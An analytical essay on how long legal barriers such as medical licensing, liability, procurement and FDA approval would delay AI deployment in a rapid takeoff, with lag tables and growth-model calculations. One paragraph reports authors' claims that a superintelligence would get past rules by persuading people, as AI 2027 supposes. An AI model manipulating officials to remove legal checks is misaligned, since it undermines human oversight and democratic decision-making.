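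*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a different defense, that overall progress depends on the average field and not the slowest one. Even if medicine made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology might still advance by a century in a decade. This is a fair point about technology, but it doesn't help a patient waiting for a drug. It also implies that the capability–impact gap could grow very wide in regulated fields while the economy as a whole grew rapidly.

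The paper gives more weight to institutions than the other works do. It asks readers to imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade, with the Cuban Missile Crisis over in 31 hours. It then describes the same century at normal speed, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions run on rigid schedules and would fall behind in the same way. By that measure, a federal rule that takes four years to write would arrive after forty years of technological change. The paper recommends removing in advance any bureaucracy that makes advanced AI needlessly hard to use in government, but it doesn't estimate how long any rule would otherwise last.

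Davidson and Hadshar mention regulation once, when describing the first stage of their industrial explosion. In that stage, AI directs human workers through phones and cameras, which might raise physical output about tenfold. They write that this could spread quickly, but that in practice it would depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". They don't discuss the law when they later estimate that fully automated robots could at first double in number in about a year.

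One of the two methods starts from the fact that US manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. It then shortens this to a year or less to account for better management by AI. The other method compares the cost of a humanoid robot, about $100,000, with the roughly $240,000 of work it might do in a year. The robot would then pay for itself in five months, but new factories take longer than that to build, so this estimate is also about a year.

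Neither method includes time for permits. Davidson and Hadshar cite Tesla's Shanghai plant as evidence that an ambitious factory can be built in under a year. That plant had the support of eager local officials, and Tesla's later plants in Texas and Germany took much longer. The estimate therefore assumes a favorable legal setting, though Davidson and Hadshar never state this. They call their work a rough research note and acknowledge that people might choose to go more slowly.

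Several authors also argue that a superintelligence would get past the rules by persuading people. *AI 2027* claims more modestly that its story would hold even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. But typical lobbyists often lose. For example, a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation failed in 2025 despite support from technology companies. The AI would have to be much better than a lobbyist to remove every barrier to the scenario's factories within a year.

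### Scenarios built for planning

Governments and think tanks also publish sets of contrasting scenarios. Around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the UK Government Office for Science prepared five scenarios for 2030. They range from AI that disappoints its investors to highly capable AI that is hard to control. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five more in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), including one in which progress levels off.

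Scenario sets like these are useful for checking whether a policy would work in several futures, but they provide little evidence about how long rules last. In the British set, how tightly society controls AI is one of the assumptions that vary between scenarios. Each scenario describes the consequences of its assumptions, so readers can't use the set to estimate how long rules would take to be relaxed.

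### How the story compares with 2026

*AI 2027* aims at "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to compare it with what has happened. Its dates for AI looked too early for a while. When it came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later, and one author's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 they pushed their model's median back by another year and a half.

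By November 2026 their forecasts had moved sharply the other way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress a lot. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The scenario was also mostly right about what would alarm the government. Astral Codex Ten predicted that people would fear AI hacking before they feared AI-enabled biological weapons, and that this fear would put intense pressure on officials to intervene. Roughly that happened after Anthropic announced Mythos. The essay also predicted restrictions on open models, but Washington's August framework did not include them.

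The US government acted sooner and more forcefully than it does in the scenario. OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional company, first withholds a model because of its dangers in January 2027, nine months after Anthropic actually did so. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a model a week after giving it to outside testers, who find that it could help amateurs make a biological weapon if stolen. The government doesn't prevent the release. In June 2026 the real government effectively took two models offline over a much smaller problem, though only for 18 days.

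The story was at least partly right about procurement. Its fictional Defense Department hires OpenBrain through an other transaction agreement, which avoids most procurement law, and gives the contract its highest priority rating, but AI still spreads slowly through the department in late 2026. The real Pentagon was trying hard to remove its own barriers that year, yet fewer than half its people were using AI in June.

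### What a scenario can show

A scenario shows that a sequence of events seems coherent to the people who wrote it, but not how likely that sequence is. Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, got comments from more than 100 people, and rewrote their scenario many times. This would catch many contradictions, but it wouldn't reveal a factor that none of the participants thought to include. Insurers and medical boards are easy to overlook when writing about superintelligence.

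Detail also makes a scenario more convincing but less likely, so a reader who finds each step plausible can easily end up far too confident in the whole. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that Congress approves special zones in time, a 50 percent chance that it also overrides state law there, and a 70 percent chance that no court gets in the way. If these chances are independent, the chance of all three is only about 18 percent. The real chances would probably be linked, because a Congress scared enough to approve the zones would also be more willing to override the states.

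Agreement between these works is also weak evidence, because they share sources. *AI 2027* refers readers to Forethought for its account of the robot economy. Astral Codex Ten and Davidson and Hadshar both rely on an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd of how quickly robot production could grow, so if that estimate is too optimistic about permits, all of these works are too.

In the scenario, going from a capable AI engineer to an AI better than all humans takes about a year. Its authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, but they give no such range for the pace of legal change. In the fastest case it would take about ten weeks, in which a government could do little more than sign emergency waivers. In the slowest it would take five years, long enough for an ordinary federal rule and about five regular sessions of most state legislatures.

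A tabletop exercise could be a fairly cheap way to estimate how long legal barriers would last. The organizers could assign players the roles of a state medical board, a malpractice insurer, a governor and a federal judge, tell them what the AI can do each month, and record when each barrier falls. Twenty runs with different players would still only record opinions, but they would show how widely those opinions differ and which role most often causes delays.

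## Estimated lags under economic shock, military urgency and rivalry with China

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a given legal barrier to AI would last in a recession, a war or a race with China. Experts have forecast related developments, such as how soon medical AI will reach patients, how common driverless taxis will be in 2030 and when a government will block an AI model. Most of these forecasts assume ordinary conditions, but they offer a rough guide to the scale of new estimates.

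### What experts have forecast

Medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often takes another three to five years to come into wide use, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). That time covers regulatory approval, fitting the system into clinics and training doctors, but the report doesn't give separate figures for each. The time spent on approval is also how long a company takes to satisfy a rule, which may be very different from how long the rule would last in a crisis.

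By contrast, programming needs no license, and AI coding assistants spread widely among developers within one to four years of release. Wide use in medicine takes about a year and a half longer, comparing the midpoints of the two ranges. The law can't explain that whole gap, because hospitals have their own reasons to be careful. Even with no rules on medical AI, wide use might still take two or three years.

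Self-driving cars are a good test of such forecasts because people have been predicting their adoption for so long. In 2017 the research firm RethinkX predicted that self-driving electric cars would account for 95 percent of US car miles by 2030, according to Automotive Fleet's *Self-Driving EVs Will Dominate Roads by 2030* (2017). Newer forecasts are far lower. In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the World Economic Forum expects large numbers of robotaxis in only 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. The median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. Goldman Sachs forecast about 8 percent of the market, up from less than 1 percent.

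The RethinkX forecast now looks badly wrong, but the newer ones could still turn out too high or too low. Goldman Sachs had counted commercial robotaxis in five US cities, but by September 1, 2026, Waymo alone was operating in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). That month it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. California had already given Waymo permission, so problems like these empty miles are part of the use lag. The World Economic Forum likewise blames slow deployment on the cost of software, infrastructure and expansion.

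Murphy and colleagues also asked about regulation. Each expert predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that restrictive rules had significantly slowed AI adoption compared with popular expectations. Because this is a forecast of opinion, it can't be converted into a lag in months. The median prediction was about a third, compared with 40 percent for both unreliable AI and the difficulty of fitting AI into organizations. The middle half of the predictions about regulation ranged from 20 to 60 percent. Some experts thought competition between the US and China would keep rules loose, while others expected a patchwork of rules to cause real delays.

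*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later survey of the same panel by the Forecasting Research Institute, did ask for dates. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. The survey closed on June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's export controls took two Anthropic models offline. The controls didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models. But two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which came very close to the kind of restriction the median expert had given a 50 percent chance by 2030.

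European experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) also thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict the development of larger models for safety reasons. Both groups seem to have underestimated how quickly an executive branch can add a barrier.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys like these have known weaknesses, including selection bias and anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first number they see. Murphy and colleagues, for example, told their panel that generative AI assisted 2 percent of US work hours, a figure that later research revised to about 4 percent.

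### A rule for estimating the lags

The ranges in this section are new estimates, not published findings. They come from applying one rule to the dated cases. The rule adds a recognition lag, which depends on the pressure, to a decision lag, which depends on the legal instrument.

| Part of the lag | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, war | 0–1 month | A war usually has an obvious first day |
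| Recognition, economic shock | 3–12 months | Statistics take months to show a recession |
| Recognition, rivalry with China | 1–12 months after a trigger, such as a Chinese model taking the lead | Mostly judgment |
| Decision, standing emergency power | Up to 10 weeks | The slowest such waiver among the past emergencies took 70 days |
| Decision, one executive controls the rule | Up to 5 weeks | Half the line above, as a judgment |
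| Decision, emergency approval of an AI product | 3–13 months | Four machine-learning products took 97 to 409 days |
| Decision, no standing power | 6 months–4 years | From a quick legislative session to a slow federal rule |
| Court challenge likely | Up to a year more at the upper end | A successful challenge can force an agency to start again |

The estimated range for a lag has no upper limit if the change requires legislation and an organized group has reason to block it, or if the same pressure has already produced new rules of that kind.

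The estimate of the use lag starts from the one to four years that coding assistants took. For the armed forces, the estimate is three months to two years, because commanders can order people to use a system. For hospitals that need new insurance policies, the upper end is five years.

The military rows in the next table cover the armed forces and their suppliers. The other rows cover civilian hospitals, except procurement under rivalry, which covers federal agencies. The confidence ratings apply only to the relaxation lag. The ends of a range could easily be wrong by a factor of two at high confidence, about three at medium confidence, and five or more at low confidence. Confidence in every use lag is low.

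| Pressure | Barrier | Likely route | Relaxation lag | Use lag | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic shock | Licensing | State legislature | 9 months or more, no upper end | 1–4 years | Low |
| Economic shock | Liability | State legislature or Congress | 9 months or more, no upper end | 1–5 years | Low |
| Economic shock | Procurement | Urgency exception | 3–14 months | 1–4 years | Medium |
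| Economic shock | Approval | FDA enforcement discretion or a new rule | 3 months–6 years | 1–4 years | Low |
| Military urgency | Licensing | Congress changes the law on military doctors | 6 months or more, no upper end | 3 months–2 years | Low |
| Military urgency | Liability | Government indemnity in defense contracts | Days–3 months | 3 months–2 years | Medium |
| Military urgency | Procurement | Urgency exception or other transaction agreement | Days–2 months | 3 months–2 years | High |
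| Military urgency | Approval | Emergency use authorization | 3–14 months | 3 months–2 years | Medium |
| Rivalry with China | Licensing | State legislatures | 7 months or more, no upper end | 1–4 years | Low |
| Rivalry with China | Liability | Congress | 7 months or more, no upper end | 1–5 years | Low |
| Rivalry with China | Procurement | Agency heads change their own rules | 1–13 months | 1–4 years | Medium |
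| Rivalry with China | Approval | FDA enforcement discretion or a new rule | 1 month or more, no upper end | 1–4 years | Low |

The estimated ranges for approval in civilian hospitals are wide because the FDA could stop enforcing a rule within a day or spend four years writing a new one and another year in court. The lower end of the range for military licensing might be too high for a war on the scale of the one the US entered in 1941, when Congress passed a major statute in eleven days.

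In every civilian row, even the fastest estimate is more than a year from the start of the pressure to wide use, so none of these deployments would fit inside a one-year takeoff. All four military deployments could, if things went well. This contrast depends heavily on the one-year minimum for civilian use, which is based on little more than the history of coding assistants. People took up ChatGPT faster than that, but using it didn't require reorganizing an institution such as a hospital.

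### Military procurement in a war

Suppose a war begins and the Defense Department wants an AI that plans defenses against drones. Officials might take up to a month to conclude that they need this AI and that ordinary bidding is too slow. The department can then use its urgency exception the same day, or take up to five weeks if its lawyers and the company argue over terms. The relaxation lag would therefore be a few days to about two months. Ukraine suspended its bidding rules four days after the Russian invasion, which is near the fast end of that range. A lawsuit probably wouldn't add much delay, since judges are reluctant to interfere with military purchases in wartime.

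After the purchase, the AI still needs an approved network, and soldiers have to train with it. With a use lag of three months to two years, the whole process takes about 3 to 26 months. The use lag accounts for 21 months of that range, while the legal process adds at most two months.

The most important assumption behind the relaxation lag estimate is that officials waive the rules for one purchase at a time. Rewriting the department's general purchasing rules would take longer. The June 2026 memorandum allowed 120 days for a similar job, twice the upper end of the range.

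### State medical licensing in a recession

Suppose mass layoffs begin in January and many people lose their employer health insurance. A state might want to let the hospital's diagnostic AI prescribe on its own to make care cheaper. State officials would probably recognize the problem between April and the following January. No emergency power clearly fits, so the legislature would have to act.

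A quick legislature might need six months, so it could lift the rule in October, nine months after the layoffs began. If the legislature took four years, the total would be five years. Wide use would then take another one to four years, if the malpractice rules had also changed. Wide use is therefore plausible 21 months after the layoffs began at the earliest.

Most of the uncertainty is about whether the legislature acts at all. Suppose, for illustration, that every state lifted its rule between nine months and five years after the start, with the lags spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The median lag would be about 23 months. If only 60 percent of states ever lifted the rule, half of all states would have done so after about 44 months. If only 40 percent did, there would be no median lag, because most states would never lift the rule.

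Recognizing the recession later matters much less, since it adds at most nine months. An existing power to waive rules for AI companies, like Utah's, would make a much larger difference. A state with this power could act within about 3 to 14 months, the same range as for procurement, without having to win a vote during a recession.

### If AI speeds up the legal process

All these ranges assume that people write and review laws at roughly today's speed. In a takeoff, AI could draft a rule, summarize the public comments and check a company's trial data in minutes. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write laws, which it said could make the process up to 70 percent faster.

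The possible saving depends on how much of the process is work and how much is compulsory waiting. If *F* is the waiting time, *W* the time spent on work and *s* the speedup from AI, the new total is

*T* = *F* + *W*/*s*

An economically significant federal rule takes about 30 months on average, by Public Citizen's count, and about four of those months are compulsory waiting. If AI made the other 26 months of work ten times faster, the rule would take 6.6 months.

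This would mainly shorten approval. At the upper end of the range for an economic shock, a rule that would have taken four years would take about eight months, and the total would fall from six years to under three. The year for recognition and the year in court would remain, unless AI shortened those too. Military procurement would hardly change, because so little paperwork is left to speed up.

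Changes to licensing laws would not come much faster either. Unless the governor calls a special session, a Texas bill that misses the regular session can wait more than nineteen months for the next one, however quickly an AI drafts it.

Officials also spend some of the 26 months bargaining with each other and with industry. AI could help both sides. A company might use it to find the right legislators and write them persuasive letters, while a medical association used it to file thousands of detailed objections. The side with the better AI might have an advantage, and in a takeoff that would probably be an AI laboratory. But doctors can keep a licensing rule without winning the argument, as long as they stop the bill that would change it.

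### If officials miss the takeoff

The recognition lags assume a visible start, which a takeoff inside a company might not have. Even people who follow AI closely can miss rapid progress. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the results noted that this meant solving only five of fifteen problems, so the score is noisy, but it came about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

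Many forecasters also considered a takeoff unlikely, which could make them slow to believe in one. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in six years at the recent pace. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 percent, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects, gave 8 percent.

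Every month that passes before officials notice what is happening adds a month to the lag in each row, which matters most where the law changes fastest. A five-month delay would raise the upper end for military procurement from two months to seven, but would make little difference to a licensing rule that takes years to repeal.

### If the pressure adds rules

An economic shock caused by AI would give legislators a reason to keep AI out of some jobs. One expert on the panel expected cultural resistance to be "very large as job losses start appearing". Job losses could be large enough to test that prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026. If AI progress was rapid, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030,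 but they gave such rapid progress only a 14 percent chance.

Retraining for displaced workers was the economists' most popular response, with about 72 percent in support, but they gave it only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy. Retraining costs money, while a ban on AI therapists or AI accountants costs a state budget almost nothing, so a legislature that wants to look active might well choose the ban.

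Rivalry with China can add rules too, because it gives officials a reason to control who can use the strongest American models.

New rules can make the actual delay longer than any of the low-end estimates in the table. If a legislature banned AI prescribing in the fourth month of a recession, it would have to repeal that ban just to return the hospital to its original legal position.

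## Adding legal delay to models of AI's economic impact

A range such as nine months to five years estimates how long a rule might last, but not how much the delay would cost. Economic models of AI could be used to estimate that cost, but most of the well-known ones have no parameter for law. They estimate what AI could do if every barrier vanished as soon as the technology was ready. A short formula can add the delay, though the results depend heavily on its other assumptions.

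### Where the law would fit in existing models

Tom Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, measures AI progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. The model simulates how quickly investment and AI's help with research would close that gap. The median time was 2.9 years, and in a tenth of the simulations it was 0.8 years or less.

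Davidson's model doesn't represent legal barriers. It assumes AI could "readily" do a task if organizations could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year, and this definition doesn't include legal permission. Open Philanthropy lists the lack of a lag between developing and deploying AI as one of the model's limitations.

Davidson discussed the problem in words instead of modeling it. The full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, and argues that regulation could make the second slower or faster than the first. If governments removed barriers gradually over decades, capabilities could rise fast while their impact rose slowly. But if more advanced AI faced shorter delays, the effects of early and late systems would reach the economy at almost the same time, making the impact more sudden than the progress in capabilities.

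Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the economy in much more detail, calculating investment, automation and output year by year. The share of tasks that AI can do depends only on effective compute. *GATE* lists rules that keep AI out of work such as a lawyer's or a judge's as a possible addition to later releases. Users can cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation, but that restricts development, not deployment.

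A user could redraw the curve that links computing power to automation in *GATE* and leave out the barred tasks. Those tasks would then open when computing power reached some level, but legislatures don't base their decisions on computing power. *GATE* also automates tasks in order of complexity, and legal barriers don't fall in that order. The law reserves prescription renewal for licensed people, even though it is simpler than programming, which anyone may do. Finally, a benevolent planner makes all the decisions in the model to maximize household consumption, and would never keep a rule just because doctors wanted it.

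The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the automation of AI research, not the wider economy, and has no obvious place for deployment rules. That is reasonable, since such rules hardly affect research inside a company, but they could still bias the model's forecasts slightly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added AI companies' revenue as one way to estimate when AI will fully automate coding, although they prefer to use measured speedups among programmers. A rule that kept AI out of clinics would reduce revenue without making the AI any less capable, so a forecast based on revenue would predict too late a date.

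The economist Charles Jones calls tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". In a 2011 article on why some countries are so much poorer than others, he argued that trouble with one essential input, such as electricity, can reduce output all along a chain of production. He later applied similar reasoning to AI with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. As Erdil and Besiroglu recount, that work includes cases in which AI automates nearly everything but growth is still limited by a few essential tasks that are hard to improve. It has no separate parameter for law either, but a task that AI is legally barred from doing is a weak link in the same way as a task it can't do.

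The only one of these models in which law changes a named parameter is a stress test from March 2026. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, asks whether rapid AI adoption could cause an economic crisis by cutting workers' incomes and therefore their spending. Firms adopt AI along an S-shaped curve:

*d*(*t*) = *D*/(1 + e^(−κ(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *d* is the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated, *D* is its long-run ceiling, *t*₀ is the midpoint of the rise and κ is the speed of the rise. Chen sets *D* at 0.8 and κ at 2, so adoption takes about 2.2 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. Safety evaluations and staged rollouts lower κ, and restrictions on one sector, such as legal services, lower it for that sector alone. Laws that require human involvement also reduce the share of tasks that AI can ever take over. Chen doesn't estimate how much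 any particular rule would lower κ.

A lower κ is an odd way to represent a ban, because it flattens the curve around a fixed midpoint, which raises adoption before that date and lowers it afterward. A year before the midpoint, firms have automated about 10 percent of the available tasks if κ is 2, and about 22 percent if κ is 1. A ban is more like moving the whole curve later. With κ at 2, if a rule delayed adoption by a year, adoption on the original midpoint date would be about 10 percent instead of 40.

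Slower adoption also gives new kinds of jobs time to appear and governments time to help people who lose their jobs, a benefit that Chen counts and the other models leave out. Chen expects new transfer programs to take one to three years, so if barriers fell in three months, the job losses could come well before the help. About 14 percent of 2,000 simulations ended in a crisis-level fall in demand, though the median outcome was benign.

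### A formula that can include the law

A formula from Erdil and Besiroglu needs only a small change. Suppose the economy consists of a very large number of tasks, and each gets some input *I* of labor and equipment. Output is

*Y* = *A* × (average of *I*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

*A* is productivity, and ρ describes how well one task can substitute for another. If ρ is below zero, tasks are complements, so an abundance of one task can't make up for a shortage of another.

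Now let AI supply unlimited input to some of the tasks. Because ρ is negative, *I*^ρ shrinks to zero for those tasks and they stop limiting output. People and equipment move to the remaining share of tasks, *f*, and each of these gets 1/*f* times as much input as before. Putting this into the formula shows that output rises by a factor of

*f*^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Erdil and Besiroglu define *f* as the share of tasks that AI can't cheaply automate. They describe laws against unsupervised AI in courtrooms or hospitals as "an artificial bottleneck". People still have to do the tasks that the law bars AI from doing, so *f* can include those too.

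With ρ = −1, the factor is 1/*f*². Suppose AI can't do 10 percent of tasks and the law bars it from another 20 percent, so *f* is 0.3. Output is then about 11 times its level before automation. If the law allowed AI to do that 20 percent, *f* would fall to 0.1 and output would be 100 times its level before automation. The legal barriers therefore reduce output by eight ninths. These shares are invented, and the huge multiples follow from assumptions that no real economy would meet.

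The multiples depend heavily on ρ. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range from −1.2 to −0.14, based on how easily capital replaces labor in the United States, which is only loosely related to how well one task replaces another. At −1.2, the two multiples are about 9 and 68. At −2, where Erdil and Besiroglu start to doubt very large increases, they are about 6 and 32. At −0.14, the second multiple is over 100 million, which is absurd and shows that the assumption of unlimited AI labor no longer holds.

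### Letting the barred tasks open

To add delay, let the barred tasks open at a constant rate:

*f*(*t*) = 0.1 + 0.2e^(−*t*/*L*)

Time *t* is in years, and *L* is the mean lag before a barred task opens. The value of *f* starts at 0.3 and falls toward 0.1. The table gives output as a multiple of its level before automation, with ρ = −1.

| Mean lag | At the start | After nine months | After one year | After three years | After ten years |
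|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 11 | 83 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| One year | 11 | 26 | 33 | 83 | 100 |
| Five years | 11 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 23 | 62 |

With a mean lag of one year, output triples in the first year, from 11 to 33 times the old level. With a mean lag of five years, it grows by 29 percent in the first year, just below Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. A five-year lag is therefore enough to keep the growth from lifting barriers under the threshold, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu thought only decades of regulation could prevent explosive growth. The earlier rise to 11 times the old level could still be explosive if it happened quickly.

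Output also lags behind the lifting of legal barriers. After one year with a one-year lag, 63 percent of the barred tasks are open, but output has risen only a quarter of the way from 11 to 100. Each remaining barrier holds back more output as the others are lifted. A government that lifted only the easy rules would therefore gain much less than one would expect from the number of rules it lifted.

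Rules that are never lifted therefore matter more than rules that are lifted slowly. If 40 percent of the barred tasks stayed closed permanently, *f* could never drop below 0.18, and output would level off at about 31 times the old level. That is slightly less than output would reach after twelve months with a one-year lag, but the limit would be permanent.

A constant rate is convenient but unrealistic. It implies that some rules end in the first week, and that a rule that has lasted five years is as likely to end next month as a new one. Officials probably lift the easiest rules first.

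The example also assumes that a task is automated on the day it becomes legal. Suppose organizations take another two years on average to start using AI for the task after the law changes. With a one-year legal lag, output would be 14 times the old level after one year instead of 33 times, and 31 times after three years instead of 83. In this example, the lag in use reduces output more than the legal delay does.

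### Less AI labor and less mobile workers

The multiples are so large because they assume that AI labor is unlimited and almost free, and that workers and equipment can move at no cost to tasks AI can't do or isn't allowed to do. Neither assumption would hold early in a takeoff. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. Chip production has grown since then, but an AI company in the middle of a takeoff might prefer to use its chips for research.

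The next table shows how the example with ρ = −1 and a one-year lag changes if AI supplies only ten times as much input to each automated task as people used to, or if displaced workers don't move at all. The second assumption is the harsher of the two settings *GATE* offers for displaced workers.

| Assumption | Barriers in place | After one year | All barriers lifted | Gain from lifting them all |
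|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited AI, workers move freely | 11 | 33 | 100 | 9 times |
| Limited AI, workers move freely | 6.3 | 8.9 | 10 | 1.6 times |
| Unlimited AI, workers stay put | 3.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 3 times |
| Limited AI, workers stay put | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.9 times |

When AI labor is limited and workers are mobile, lifting every barrier raises output by 60 percent instead of ninefold. The barred tasks still limit output, but so does the shortage of AI for the automated tasks. A legal delay therefore reduces output much less when AI is scarce, and the loss grows as AI becomes plentiful. This may be one reason pressure on old rules builds up late.

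Licensing rules that bar AI from a task can also keep out displaced workers, whom the basic example assumes can move into it. A laid-off accountant, for instance, can't start treating patients next month. If AI labor is unlimited and workers can move into the tasks that AI can't do, but not the legally barred ones, output with the barriers in place is only 4.7 times the old level, not 11 times. The same licensing rules therefore do more harm than the basic example suggests. A state could reduce that harm by letting more people qualify, even if it kept AI out.

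Machines and buildings also limit output. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, if physical capital and technology stayed fixed, even infinite cognitive labor would raise output only about fourfold in Davidson's model, less than the factor of 11 that the simple example starts with. Lifting every legal barrier might therefore raise total output fairly little in the first months of a takeoff, before many new factories are built, though it could still matter greatly to a patient who can't find a doctor.

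### Whether the takeoff ends first

The share of barred tasks that open during a takeoff is 1 − e^(−*T*/*L*), where *T* is the length of the takeoff and *L* is the mean lag. In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed in 2025 at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75 percent. Davidson's median is 2.9 years, but for a somewhat different interval, from when AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them.

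| Length of takeoff | Three-month lag | One-year lag | Five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 95% open | 53% open | 14% open |
| A year and a half | Almost all open | 78% open | 26% open |
| 2.9 years | Almost all open | 94% open | 44% open |

A mean lag of one year is short for a statute or an ordinary federal rule, but longer than a nine-month takeoff. Slightly more than half of the barred tasks would nevertheless have opened by the end of that takeoff, because the constant rate lets some of them open early. If every rule took exactly a year to change, none of the tasks would have opened by then. The mean lag has to be longer than about 13 months for capability to peak before most of the barred tasks open.

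In the table, the takeoff and the pressure on the rules are assumed to start on the same day. If officials instead noticed a nine-month takeoff five months late, only 28 percent of the tasks would be open to AI by its end with a one-year lag. A legislature that began work before AI could do a task might finish by the time the AI was ready, in which case the law would cause no delay.

Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's model, gave a 30 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year and a 60 percent chance of doing so in less than three years. More recent evidence points to faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it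 historically did, mostly because of help from AI. They calculate that this acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### If military and industrial tasks open first

Selective relaxation means that different tasks have different lags. Suppose a quarter of the barred tasks are military or industrial and open with a mean lag of three months, while the rest are civilian services with a mean lag of five years. Then

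*f*(*t*) = 0.1 + 0.05e^(−*t*/0.25) + 0.15e^(−*t*/5)

With unlimited AI labor and ρ = −1, output is about 20 times the old level after one year and 30 times after three. Almost all of the military and industrial tasks are open to AI within a year. If the civilian tasks never opened, *f* would stay at 0.25 and output would stop at 16 times the old level, compared with 11 times before any barrier fell.

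This probably understates what a government could gain from selectively relaxing the barriers. The formula gives every task the same weight and makes each one depend on all the others, so a shortage of doctors holds back steel production as much as hospital care. But a robot factory doesn't need an AI that can prescribe drugs. If a special economic zone could run without the barred services, its output might grow almost as fast as it would with no barriers, while the economy around it changed slowly. The formula also omits the later growth made possible by the machines that industrial tasks produce.

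Total output is a poor measure of military strength. A country could build a decisive lead in drones even if its economy grew little faster than its rival's because the law barred AI from work in clinics and courts. This weakens the argument that a race with China requires a government to lift every rule limiting AI.

### How much work the law reserves for people

The invented 20 percent of barred tasks is the weakest number in the example, and there seems to be no direct estimate to replace it. The nearest statistic is the share of workers who hold an occupational license, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts at a little over a fifth of employed Americans. A 2008 survey by the economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger put it at 29 percent.

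Neither figure can serve as *f*, or even as the barred part of it, because a license belongs to a person, while *f* counts tasks. A doctor spends much of the day writing notes and answering messages, and AI can legally help with both. Many states also license electricians and hairdressers, but AI can't do most of their work without better robots. Those tasks are already in the 10 percent that AI can't do, so counting them again as barred would exaggerate the effect of the law.

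The license figures also leave out some barriers. An unlicensed programmer who writes software for a medical device works under the FDA's rules, and a company may avoid using AI because its insurer won't cover that use. Finally, the formula needs each task's importance to production, which a count of workers doesn't measure. For example, a single required signature could hold up a process that AI has otherwise automated.

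Chen estimates that AI could eventually do 40 to 80 percent of tasks. The rest include work that the law requires humans to do, but also physical work, creativity and social judgment, and Chen doesn't separate them. After allowing for incomplete adoption, Chen's midpoint estimate is that firms would automate about 48 percent of tasks. That makes *f* 0.52, and the formula then gives output of only 3.7 times the old level.

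A better estimate would have to consider each task separately. Researchers have already rated thousands of work tasks by whether AI can do them. They could also record whether the law requires a person to do the task, supervise it or only sign the result, and which official could change that requirement.
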